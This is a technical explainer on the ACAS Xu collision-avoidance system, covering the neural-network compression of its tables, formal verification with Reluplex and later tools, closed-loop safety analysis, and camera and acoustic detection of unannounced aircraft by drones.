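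A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter, using the costs at each step to calculate the expected costs one step earlier. This method, called dynamic programming, gives every action in every state a score, which is the expected total cost of taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. The system chooses the action with the lowest score.

In an example with invented numbers, a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and a turn has a penalty of 1. If the intruder is close, the chance of a collision might be 3% without a turn and 0.2% with one. The expected penalty is then 30 for flying on and 3 for turning, so the system turns. If the intruder is far away and the chances are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalty is 0.5 for flying on and 1.1 for turning, so the system does nothing.

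The state in the prototype has seven parts, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, list as follows:

- the distance to the intruder, ρ
- the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, θ
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, ψ
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, τ
- the previous advisory

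ACAS Xu has five horizontal advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no manoeuvre is necessary, "weak left" and "weak right" command a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" command 3 degrees per second. Because the previous advisory is part of the state, the scores can favour keeping it, which gives the system some of the hysteresis described in the previous section.

The table holds scores only at the points of a grid, so in flight the system interpolates by averaging the scores at the surrounding points, giving nearer points more weight. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 2 at one grid point and 10 at the next, while "weak left" scores 4 and 6. Halfway between them the averages are 6 and 5, and the system turns left because the lower score wins. The scores tie a third of the way along, where the advisory switches abruptly from "clear of conflict" to "weak left"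 even though the scores change smoothly.

The name ACAS Xu refers both to a table-based system, which RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE have standardised as DO-386 and ED-275, and to neural networks derived from the horizontal table of an early prototype. Researchers also use two simpler open-source systems modelled on the prototypes, HCAS for horizontal avoidance and VCAS for vertical. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the standardised systems have up to ten thousand times as many states as the HCAS and VCAS tables. A proof about the research networks, or a fault found in them, therefore does not carry over to the standardised system.

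### From gigabytes to 45 small networks

Engineers used networks to save memory. Christensen and colleagues put the raw output of the dynamic programming at hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeds 2 GB after thinning by a factor of about 180, whereas recent versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB of working memory.

The first proposal used a single network. To make each calculation faster, the developers then replaced it with 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds. In flight, the system selects the network for the current combination and gives it the other five quantities. The network scores each of the five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

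Each network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, with 13,000 weights and 305 biases. The 45 networks together have about 600,000 parameters, or 2.4 MB at four bytes each, consistent with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues report. They add that early tests showed no loss of safety, and that the networks sometimes did better than the table because their output is continuous. But Katz and colleagues did not consider the tests, which consisted of 1.5 million simulated encounters, enough to rule out faults between the tested points.

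### A two-node network worked by hand

The nodes in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each is either active, passing on its sum, or inactive, outputting zero. Once the active nodes are known, the network reduces to a linear formula. The difficulty is that 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of active and inactive states.

A network with one input *x* between 0 and 4 and two hidden nodes is small enough to check by hand:

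*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* − 1), *h*₂ = ReLU(3 − *x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Let *y* be the score for "clear of conflict", and let "weak left" always score 1.5. For the system to always turn, *y* must stay above 1.5. A solver searches for a violation, an input *x* with *y* ≤ 1.5. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Simple bounds don't settle the question. Each node gives a value between 0 and 3, so *y* lies somewhere between 0 and 6. The solver therefore splits on the first node:

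- If *h*₁ is inactive, then *x* ≤ 1. The sum entering the second node is at least 2, so *h*₂ must be active and needs no split of its own. Then *y* = 3 − *x*, which is at least 2.
- If *h*₁ is active, then *x* ≥ 1, and the second node can still be in either state. When it is active, *y* = (*x* − 1) + (3 − *x*) = 2. When it is inactive, *x* ≥ 3 and *y* = *x* − 1, which is again at least 2.

No case allows a value of 1.5, so the property holds. Two nodes, each either active or inactive, have four combinations, but the solver had to examine only three because the bounds ruled out the case with both nodes inactive.

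Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, also tries to avoid splitting at all. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a node's output not to match its input and repairing the mismatch later. To check whether *y* can equal 2.5, for example, the solver might start at *x* = 0 and set *h*₂ to 2.5 and *h*₁ to 0. The sum entering the second node is 3, which doesn't match *h*₂, so the solver changes the sum to 2.5 by moving *x* to 0.5. The sum entering the first node is then −0.5, which correctly gives 0. Every equation now holds, so the solver has shown that *y* can equal 2.5 without splitting. Reluplex splits on a node only after repairing it five times.

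Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But on the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the nodes often determined the rest. They tested Reluplex and five existing solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of the others solved three.

### What Reluplex proved

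The property that the system should turn when an intruder is near and directly ahead (property 3 below) has this formal version, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, ownship speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

An angle ψ of 3.14 would be exactly head-on. To look for a violation, the solver adds to the input conditions four inequalities stating that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any other score. Katz and colleagues checked this property on 42 networks. They left out the three used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last a minute or more, because doing nothing may be right in those cases.

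| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
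| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
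| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The two kinds of violation had different causes. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues decided that the networks were acceptable and the expectation behind the property was wrong. Because the scores favour the previous advisory, a network can rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. A proof that a network satisfies a property does not show that the property is correct. The ten properties were also written after the networks existed, and they fall far short of the complete set of requirements that DO-178C assumes.

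Katz and colleagues also tested whether the advisory stays the same when each of the five inputs changes by up to δ from a chosen point, in the network's scaled units. At one of the five points tested, the advisory could change for a δ of 0.05 but not for 0.025. At another, it stayed the same even for 0.1. This test can't succeed everywhere, because near a boundary between advisories even a tiny change in the inputs can change the advisory. The slope limit from the previous section, which restricts how far the scores can change, is a better requirement for the whole input space, but Reluplex could prove it only for small networks.

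### The same networks in 2026

Verification tools have since become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, proving that the property held in 139 cases and was violated in 47. The total of 186 fits the ten properties above if the organisers tested the first four on all 45 networks. The competition allows at most six hours for each set of questions, which is an average of just under two minutes per ACAS Xu question. Some of the speed comes from newer hardware, since all three tools ran on graphics processors.

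The best tools bound the output of each node whose state is unknown between two straight lines, and carry these lines through the network. In the hand-worked example, *h*₁ is never less than *x* − 1 and *h*₂ is never less than 3 − *x*. Adding the two gives *y* ≥ 2 without a split, because *x* cancels out. The simple bounds were weaker because they treated the nodes as independent. When the lines are too loose to settle a question, the tool splits a node and tries again.

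This success applies to small networks with five inputs. In the same competition, the best tool answered 38 of 60 questions about networks that classify small images. The proposer had chosen those questions partly for their difficulty.

Verifiers sometimes make mistakes. In the competition, one tool received penalties for three answers on the ACAS Xu questions, another for one, and an early version of a third for 46. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input, but there is no equally simple way to check a claim that a property holds. Some verifiers therefore produce proofs that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to shorten such proofs, on the ACAS Xu networks among others. The competition's organisers would eventually like to require these proofs.

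Another problem is that verifiers usually treat a network as an exact formula, while the computer in the aircraft rounds after every operation. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this difference to find inputs that violated the robustness claims of a supposedly exact verifier. Reluplex is also vulnerable to rounding error. It measures its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and resets itself if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee a correct answer.

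Ladner and colleagues met a related problem when judging the competition. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input, and a counterexample that needs a tolerance on the output no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof. Even so, a result very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. For an aircraft, the obvious precaution is to prove each property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error, and to treat any region where the property holds by less than that margin as unproved.

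Other recent work replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the chance that a random input violates a property, and tests the method on the ACAS Xu networks. These limits are closer to the failure rates that a safety assessment uses, but they depend on how often each kind of encounter occurs, which can't be determined from the network.

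### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Property 3 also shows that a proof about one network establishes little about collisions. The aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and close at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship about 22 ft sideways in that time. This is far too late to prevent a near mid-air collision, which at the same height means a horizontal separation of less than 500 ft. The proof is still useful as a check against gross errors. But avoiding the collision depends on all the advisories in the preceding minute. Each advisory changes the position in which the next one applies and may bring a different network into use. Closed-loop verification has to cover the whole sequence, including the motion of the aircraft.

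In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer checked whether the HCAS networks could allow a near collision. They divided the possible encounters into small cells, found every advisory the networks could issue in each cell, and traced which cells the aircraft could reach next. If no chain of cells leads to a near collision, the system is safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, report that this method produced a safety guarantee using 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The method can also allow for sensor error, imprecise turns and pilot delay. But the networks were smaller than the original 45 ACAS Xu networks, and both aircraft flew at fixed speeds, 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. A failed proof would not have shown that a collision was possible, because the cells include some motions that cannot happen.

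Bak and Tran took on the original 45 networks and their full range of speeds. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, turns that follow each advisory exactly and at once, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. They then worked backwards from every possible near collision:

1. Divide the near collisions into cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
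3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which means the cell is safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system does nothing. In that case an encounter exists that starts normally and ends in a near collision.

To make the third step manageable, they rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network then has only finitely many inputs, and each can be checked by running the network once. They replayed any collision they found this way on the original networks without rounding.

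The first search used 1,267,200 cells and usually found a near collision in less than a minute. The original networks also failed in the replay. In one encounter, the ownship was slow, and the aircraft met even though the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range. In another, a faster intruder was coming from behind, and the ownship was already moving out of its path and would have avoided a collision without the system, but the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

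In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the intruder flew at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the command switched from "weak left" to "strong right", just as θ passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind, so the input jumped because of how the angle was encoded, although nothing in the encounter had changed abruptly. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely root cause of the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same kind of jump makes HCAS harder to learn, and suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which change smoothly.

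With restricted speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, but they found a collision again at 950 to 1,000 ft/s. They also repeated Julian and Kochenderfer's fixed-speed case with the larger original networks and proved the rounded version safe in about a minute. These proofs apply only when the networks' inputs are rounded, so an aircraft would have to round the inputs too.

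For comparison, Bak and Tran ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the same number as in the original tests. When the aircraft were at the same height, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When they were converging vertically, only about one batch in 14 contained any. In the same-height failures, the ownship averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s. No failure in the 150 million same-height simulations had an ownship faster than 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

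The simulations drew all speeds and angles evenly, so the rate of seventeen in 1.5 million, or about one in 88,000, does not apply to real traffic. The slow aircraft may also have been able to escape. An intruder closing at 1,131 ft/s from 60,760 ft takes 54 seconds to arrive, and an ownship at 133 ft/s that holds a strong turn for 30 seconds moves about 2,500 ft to the side of its old course. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix their slow-ownship case, but given these figures, the choice of advisories probably matters too.

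The word "unsafe" in the paper's title applies to the compressed prototype. The paper's assumptions make the finding stronger, because neither bad sensors nor a slow pilot can explain the collisions. The finding does not show that compression caused them, because the search covered only the networks, and the table they imitate might have failed in some of the same encounters. The tail chase also shows a limit of the risk ratio, the usual measure for these systems, since a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few can still have a good ratio.

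### Faults in the table

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues analysed the ACAS X tables directly. Katz and colleagues describe their aim as identifying input regions where collisions cannot occur. Jeannin's team proved the conditions under which a vertical advisory is safe, compared them with the advisories of the version then under development, and found that some advisories conflicted with the conditions.

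This can happen because the table minimises an expected penalty that covers turns as well as collisions. In the invented example above, the system stayed on course with a 0.05% chance of collision, although a turn would have cut the chance to 0.01%, because the penalty for turning outweighed the benefit of the lower risk. The grid and the model of intruder behaviour add further errors. A conventional table therefore also needs closed-loop analysis, and a network that matched it perfectly would have the same faults.

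If memory is the main problem, the table can be shrunk without a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) represents the table's decisions as a graph that tests the input one bit at a time and stores repeated parts only once. To check that the system advises "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder approaches from behind, the method intersects three sets: the inputs that fit the description, the decisions in the table, and every decision other than "clear of conflict". If the intersection is empty, the property holds exactly. The method can also handle conditions that relate two inputs, such as one speed being lower than the other.

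### Keeping the table where the networks disagree with it

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues proposed using a network only where they can prove that it agrees with the table, and keeping the table everywhere else. The part of the table they keep is called the safety net.

In the design Christensen and colleagues describe, the values in the table's grid divide the inputs into boxes. For each box, a verification tool checks whether every advisory the network can issue there is consistent with the table. This tool is fast but leaves some boxes undecided, so two slower solvers, one of them Reluplex, check those. Any box still without a proof is stored in the safety net. In flight, a conventional program checks whether the current state falls in a stored box. If so, it uses the table, and otherwise it runs the network.

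This restores much of the chain that a learned component breaks. The table becomes the detailed requirement, and the developer can verify the network against it box by box rather than relying on a sample of tests. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, presents the argument in the form that a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group is preparing for its standard on learned components.

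The published demonstration covered a small part of the problem, with τ fixed at zero and the two speeds at 438 and 414 ft/s, which left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. One type of network agreed with the table in 95.4% of cases and needed a 162 kB safety net, while another agreed in 95.8% and needed 39 kB. Keeping 4.6% of a 2 GB table would take about 92 MB, which would fit in a computer with 512 MB, but that share may change when the speeds vary.

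The size of the networks is less clear. Christensen and colleagues give 122 MB for the smaller version, which has 50 nodes per layer. That is hard to reconcile with the 2.4 MB calculated above for all 45 original networks, or with the reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB reported for the networks in slides by Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the hybrid design. The 122 MB figure may have the wrong unit.

The boxes that fail are likely to lie along the boundaries between advisories, where a small error in a score changes the choice. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" at some corners of a box and "weak left" at the others. If the check accepts either advisory inside that box, the network may switch anywhere within it, and the proof ensures that the boundary is off by at most the width of a box. If the network switches in the next box, where all the corners agree, the proof fails and the system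 uses the table there. The parts of the table kept in memory are therefore those where the network is least reliable. The advisory still changes abruptly at the boundary, and noise in the intruder's measured position can still move the state back and forth across it.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for the whole of HCAS and VCAS and published the code. They trained each network on every point of the table, with no separate test data, because the network only has to memorise a finite list. They then ran each network on every point and stored the points it got wrong. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes worked best, as long as they were trained to predict only the best advisory and not all the scores. These networks got at least 97% of the points right. Together, the network and safety net were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HCAS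 and more than ten times smaller for VCAS, and they matched the table at every point.

That guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas Damour and colleagues check whole boxes. An aircraft is almost never exactly on a grid point, and between grid points the network could issue any advisory. Rounding the input to the nearest point would restore the guarantee but make the input less accurate. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so rounding could shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 ft away, that changes the position given to the network by nearly 1,600 ft. Rounding would also make the system suitable for Bak and Tran's backward search, which could then test whether the advisories, from either the network or the table, keep the aircraft apart.

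## Detecting aircraft that do not announce themselves

The ACAS Xu networks receive the intruder's distance, direction and speed as numbers, and every proof about the networks assumes those numbers are correct. An airliner gets them largely from the other aircraft's transponder, a radio that reports that aircraft's identity, altitude and often position. But gliders, balloons and many light aircraft carry no transponder. The drone delivery company Zipline says that about 30% of the small private aircraft it meets do not transmit their location (*Zipline*, sUAS News, 2023). A learned component that processes images or sound often has to detect these non-cooperative aircraft before a drone can avoid them.

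### What each sensor can find

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, compared the available sensors in *Transforming Aviation* (2026). To detect aircraft that do announce themselves, drone operators preferred ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. One operator's drones pick up these broadcasts from a few miles away. Cloud and darkness don't affect the signal, but hills can block it, and jamming can leave the broadcast without a GPS position. US rules generally let drones receive ADS-B but not transmit it, because the FAA fears that so many drones transmitting would saturate the frequency.

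Radar can detect aircraft that transmit nothing, and it works at night. But its echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range with the same antenna takes 16 times the transmitted power. Zipline's engineers concluded that a radar with long range and all-round coverage would weigh more than their drone. A radar on the ground adds no weight to the aircraft, but it limits the operator to the area it covers.

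Cameras are much lighter. The six-camera unit in *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) weighs about 1.6 kg, including a computer that can draw tens of watts. Microphones are lighter still and pick up sound from every direction.

| Sensor | Aircraft it can find | Range | Main limits | Load on a small drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Only those that broadcast | A few miles | Hills, GPS failure | Very small |
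| Ground radar | Any that reflect enough | Varies, can be short | Fixed location, hills | None |
| Onboard radar | Any that reflect enough | Depends on power and antenna | Weight and power | Too heavy for long all-round range |
| Cameras | Any in plain view | About 700 m for reliable tracking in one test | Cloud, haze, darkness, birds, cluttered background | 1.6 kg for six cameras and computer |
| Microphones | Any that are loud enough | 2,000 m or more, according to Zipline | Wind, road noise, quiet aircraft | Light, but adds drag |

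### Twenty seconds and eleven pixels

Suppose a drone at 30 m/s meets a light aircraft at 90 m/s (about 175 knots) head-on. They close at 120 m/s, so if the drone detects the aircraft at 2,400 m, it has 20 seconds. Allow 3 seconds to confirm that the detection is a real aircraft and 1 second to choose a manoeuvre and start it. The drone then has to move at least 500 ft (152 m) sideways to avoid a near mid-air collision. In a turn at 3 degrees per second, the strong turn of ACAS Xu, its path has a radius *R* of 573 m, and after *t* seconds it has moved sideways by

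*R*(1 − cos(3*t*°))

This reaches 152 m after 14.3 seconds. The total is 18.3 seconds, so the drone must detect the aircraft while it is still about 2,200 m away. A small drone that can turn at 30 degrees per second needs only 6.2 seconds for the manoeuvre, which reduces the required detection range to about 1,200 m.

A camera with an 8 mm lens and pixels 3.45 micrometres across, roughly what Kapoor and colleagues used, has a focal length of 2,319 pixels. An object of width *w* at distance *D* appears 2,319 × *w*/*D* pixels wide. At 2,400 m, a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan is about 11 pixels wide in an image of 5 million pixels. Its fuselage is about one pixel wide, and a wing 20 cm thick fills only a fifth of a pixel's height, so most of its contrast with the sky is lost. Doubling the focal length would double the aircraft's width in pixels, but covering the same view would take about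 four times as many cameras.

Movement is of limited help in detecting an intruder on a collision course. If both aircraft hold constant speeds, each stays in the same direction as seen from the other, so the intruder hardly moves across the image until it is close. *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) reports that general-purpose detectors also do badly on objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels. The light aircraft's wings don't span 32 pixels until it is 800 m away, less than 7 seconds from collision.

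### From images to a track

Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *AirTrack*, describe a system built for such small targets. It processes each new image together with the one before:

1. A network estimates how the background has shifted between the two images, mainly from the textured ground below the horizon. The system shifts one image to cancel the camera's own motion.
2. A second network examines both images at full resolution and produces a map of scores for how likely each small patch is to contain the centre of an aircraft. It also estimates the aircraft's size in the image, its distance, and how far it has moved since the last image.
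3. A larger network looks again at a crop around each of the four highest scores.
4. The tracker subtracts the estimated movement to work out where the aircraft was in the previous image. If an existing track ends near that point, the tracker extends it, and otherwise it starts a new one.
5. Another network classifies each crop as "aircraft" or "not aircraft", to remove false alarms.
6. A Kalman filter, a conventional method for combining noisy measurements over time, smooths the track.

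The system can also estimate the time to closest approach without knowing the distance, because an approaching aircraft grows in the image. If its width grows from *s*₁ to *s*₂ pixels in Δ*t* seconds, the time left is Δ*t*/(*s*₂/*s*₁ − 1). Growth from 10 to 11 pixels in 2 seconds gives 20 seconds. If the second width is wrongly measured as 12 pixels, the estimate drops to 10 seconds. At long range, the filter therefore needs many images before the estimate is very useful.

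Lowering the score at which the system reports an aircraft reduces misses but produces more false alarms. A miss can end in a collision, whereas a false alarm usually causes only a detour. Still, a needless turn can take the drone towards other traffic, and operators may switch off a system that keeps reacting to birds.

In *UAS Sense and Avoid Integrity and Continuity*, Jamoom, Canolla and colleagues borrow two terms from aircraft navigation to distinguish these consequences. Integrity risk is the chance that a hazard exists and the system gives no timely warning. Continuity risk is the chance that the system interrupts the flight, which a detector does mostly through false or early alerts. Navigation requirements for landing can limit integrity risk to on the order of one in a billion and continuity risk to one in a million, which implies that a missing warning is far more serious than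 an interruption.

### Results on recorded flights

Ghosh and colleagues trained AirTrack on the Airborne Object Tracking dataset, which Amazon's drone-delivery division released in 2021 for a public competition. The dataset contains about 5,000 two-minute flight sequences at ten images per second, with over 3.3 million labelled images. Where the labels include distance, the middle half of the distances are between 600 and 2,000 m. About 80% of the targets are above the horizon and 19% below it, and only 5% of the sequences have poor visibility.

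The AirTrack paper compared its system with two existing ones on held-out sequences and the team's own flight recordings. An encounter counted as detected if the system tracked the aircraft for at least 3 seconds before it came within 2,000 ft (610 m).

| System | Aircraft found, per image | Encounters detected | False alarms per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 with a standard tracker | 33% | 88.7% | 98.7 |
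| Siam-MOT | 43% | 93.8% | 5.0 |
| AirTrack without its final classifier | 48% | 95.4% | 11.1 |
| AirTrack, complete | 46% | 96.4% | 1.8 |

The final classifier removes five-sixths of the false alarms and discards few real aircraft. At ten images per second, the remaining 1.8 false alarms per 1,000 images still amount to about 65 an hour for each camera, though some of these will be the same object in successive images. In 3.6% of encounters, the complete system had not detected the other aircraft by the point where only 5 seconds remained at 120 m/s.

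ASTM F3442, a detect-and-avoid standard for drones up to 25 ft across and slower than 100 knots, does not prescribe a type of sensor. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the 2020 edition requires the system to track an intruding aircraft with at least 95% probability at the necessary range and estimate its distance to within 15%. The necessary range depends on the drone's speed and turn rate, and on how accurately the system measures the intruder's angular motion. With an error of 0.9 degrees per second, a 60-knot drone needs 703 m if it turns at 31.5 degrees per second and 963 m if it turns at 10.5 degrees per second. A 30-knot drone needs 1,222 m even if it turns at 63 degrees per second, presumably because it takes longer to move out of the way.

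AirTrack held a track with more than 95% probability out to about 700 m, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it meets the standard for two of the five drone types they list. One of those two needs 703 m, which leaves no margin. The standard doesn't define how to calculate the probability, so they used the share of images in which the system tracked the aircraft. A high overall share can hide poor tracking of one group, such as aircraft below the horizon. If these made up 19% of the targets within 700 m, as they do in the whole dataset, the system could reach 95% while tracking only 74% of them, provided it tracked all the others.

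RTCA's DO-365, written for larger unmanned aircraft, requires much longer detection ranges. Jamoom and colleagues give the thresholds from a draft of this standard. Two aircraft are no longer "well clear" when they will pass within 4,000 ft horizontally, are within 450 ft vertically, and have a modified time to closest approach of 35 seconds or less. The modified time is (*r*² − *D*²)/(*rv*) for distance *r*, closing speed *v* and *D* = 4,000 ft, which makes the system react earlier to slow approaches. The system must warn at least 15 seconds before the aircraft stop being well clear, but a warning more than 55 seconds ahead counts as early. In a head-on encounter at 120 m/s, the modified time reaches 35 seconds at 4.5 km, so the latest acceptable warning comes at 6.3 km. At that distance, the light aircraft's wings span 4 pixels in the example camera's image.

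### How detection feeds into the risk ratio

A detection rate alone doesn't show how many collisions a system prevents. The usual measure for that is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Let *p* be the probability of detecting the intruder in time, *q* the share of detected intruders that the manoeuvre still fails to avoid, and *c* the number of new near collisions that the system causes, as a share of the original number. Then

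risk ratio = (1 − *p*) + *pq* + *c*

Suppose 1,000 encounters would all end in a near collision without the system. If the system detects 950 of the intruders in time, the 50 it misses still result in near collisions. If the manoeuvre fails in 10% of the detected cases, that adds 95 near collisions, and 5 needless turns into other traffic bring the total to 150, a risk ratio of 0.15. Even if every manoeuvre worked and none caused a new near collision, the missed intruders would leave a ratio of 0.05. If the system detected only 800 intruders in time, with the same failure rate and 5 needless turns, the ratio would be 0.285.

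To calculate a risk ratio, engineers simulate very many encounters with and without the system. They draw the encounters from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly in a given airspace. Jamoom and colleagues use one from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to decide how sharply an intruder might speed up or slow down. Such a model is more realistic than the ACAS Xu simulations that drew all speeds and angles evenly, but only for traffic that resembles its data. A model of light aircraft at 5,000 ft may be little help to an operator in predicting how crop dusters fly at 200 ft.

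Jamoom and colleagues also object that the risk ratio is only a relative measure. A ratio of 0.15 could leave one near collision per 10,000 hours in busy airspace and one per 10 million hours over a desert. The kind of safety assessment that produces the one-in-a-billion figure requires the absolute rate, which also depends on how often encounters occur.

### Misses that share a cause

A detector's average success rate per image does not determine how often it misses an aircraft throughout an encounter, because misses in successive images can share a cause. Suppose a detector finds 90% of aircraft in clear air and none in haze, and 5% of encounters happen in haze. Its average over all images is 85.5%. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.145¹⁰, or about one in 240 million, but this detector misses the aircraft in every image in one encounter in 20. A faster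 camera would only produce more images of the same haze. A hill behind the aircraft has the same effect as haze.

Kapoor and colleagues connected AirTrack to a conventional controller that changes the drone's course to keep a minimum distance from other aircraft. They ran 12,000 simulated encounters on the drone's own computer, using rendered images. These covered three geometries (head-on, overtaking and crossing), ten combinations of weather and light, and intruders above and below the horizon. Without avoidance, every encounter would have broken the distance limit. With avoidance, the overall risk ratio was 0.51, but this average hides a large difference between intruders above the horizon, where 605 of 6,000 encounters still broke the limit (a ratio of 0.10), and those below it, where 5,466 of 6,000 did (0.91).

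In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the same detector found, in any single image, 59% of aircraft above the horizon and 36% of those below it. If the images were independent, a detector with a 36% chance per image would miss an aircraft in ten images in a row only about 1% of the time. The simulations used different images, and a track takes more than one detection, but these differences are unlikely to explain a failure rate of 91%. Kapoor and colleagues say that the system cannot hold a consistent track when the background changes quickly, and they also suspect that the network learned shortcuts from its training data.

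The real flights show the same pattern. A six-rotor drone flying at 10 m/s met other drones at closing speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. Violations of the distance limit fell from 17 without avoidance to 4 with it, and all 4 involved an intruder below the horizon. The six matching flights above the horizon had no violations. That is encouraging, but a system that violated the limit on 39% of flights would still have a 5% chance of completing six without a violation. Only two flights tested the highest closing speed, 40 m/s, which is a third of the closing speed in the example above.

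Kapoor and colleagues calculate that the system can reliably detect the two kinds of intruder drone at 287 and 525 m, which leaves 13 to 14 seconds in the head-on tests. They assume a target must span 14 pixels, a figure they derived from AirTrack's results with a helicopter. Their calculation is consistent with the camera's full resolution, but they report that the network's input has half that resolution in each direction, so the real ranges may be shorter.

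Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the controller's mathematical guarantee of keeping the aircraft apart holds only if the detector always reports the intruder accurately. The controller acts only while a track exists. The filter can maintain a track across a few missed images, but if the detector never finds the intruder, the controller takes no action to avoid it.

### Listening for aircraft

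Adding a sensor with different weaknesses helps more than adding images. If a camera and a set of microphones each missed 10% of aircraft independently, both would miss only 1%. Microphones can pick up an aircraft in haze or against a hillside, where a camera may miss it. But a glider is thin, often white, and nearly silent, so both sensors may miss it.

Zipline chose microphones after trying other sensors. It places eight slim probes along the wing, where air flows past at about 70 mph, according to Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*. The system compares the times at which a sound reaches each microphone, a method called beamforming. If two microphones are 1 m apart and the sound reaches one of them 2 milliseconds later, it travelled 0.68 m further, which puts the source 43 degrees from straight ahead of the pair. Two microphones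 alone cannot show whether the source is in front or behind. Learned models then separate the sound of an aircraft from the wind and the drone's own noise.

The tracker cannot locate an aircraft from the direction of its sound alone, so it maintains thousands of guesses, each with a location, a velocity and a type of aircraft. As new sound arrives, it drops the guesses that fit badly, and the remaining guesses cluster around the likely source. The drone can then stay on course, move away or return home.

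*Zipline unveils first onboard, acoustic detection & avoidance system for autonomous drones* (sUAS News, 2022) reports the company's claim that the system has a range of up to 2,000 m, while *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries* (FreightWaves) gives up to 2 miles (3.2 km). The time sound takes to reach the drone shortens the warning. If an aircraft is 2,000 m away when it makes a sound, and the two close head-on at 120 m/s, the drone hears it 5.4 seconds later, when the aircraft is 1,350 m away. The drone then has 11 seconds before a collision, compared with 17 if it had heard the sound instantly.

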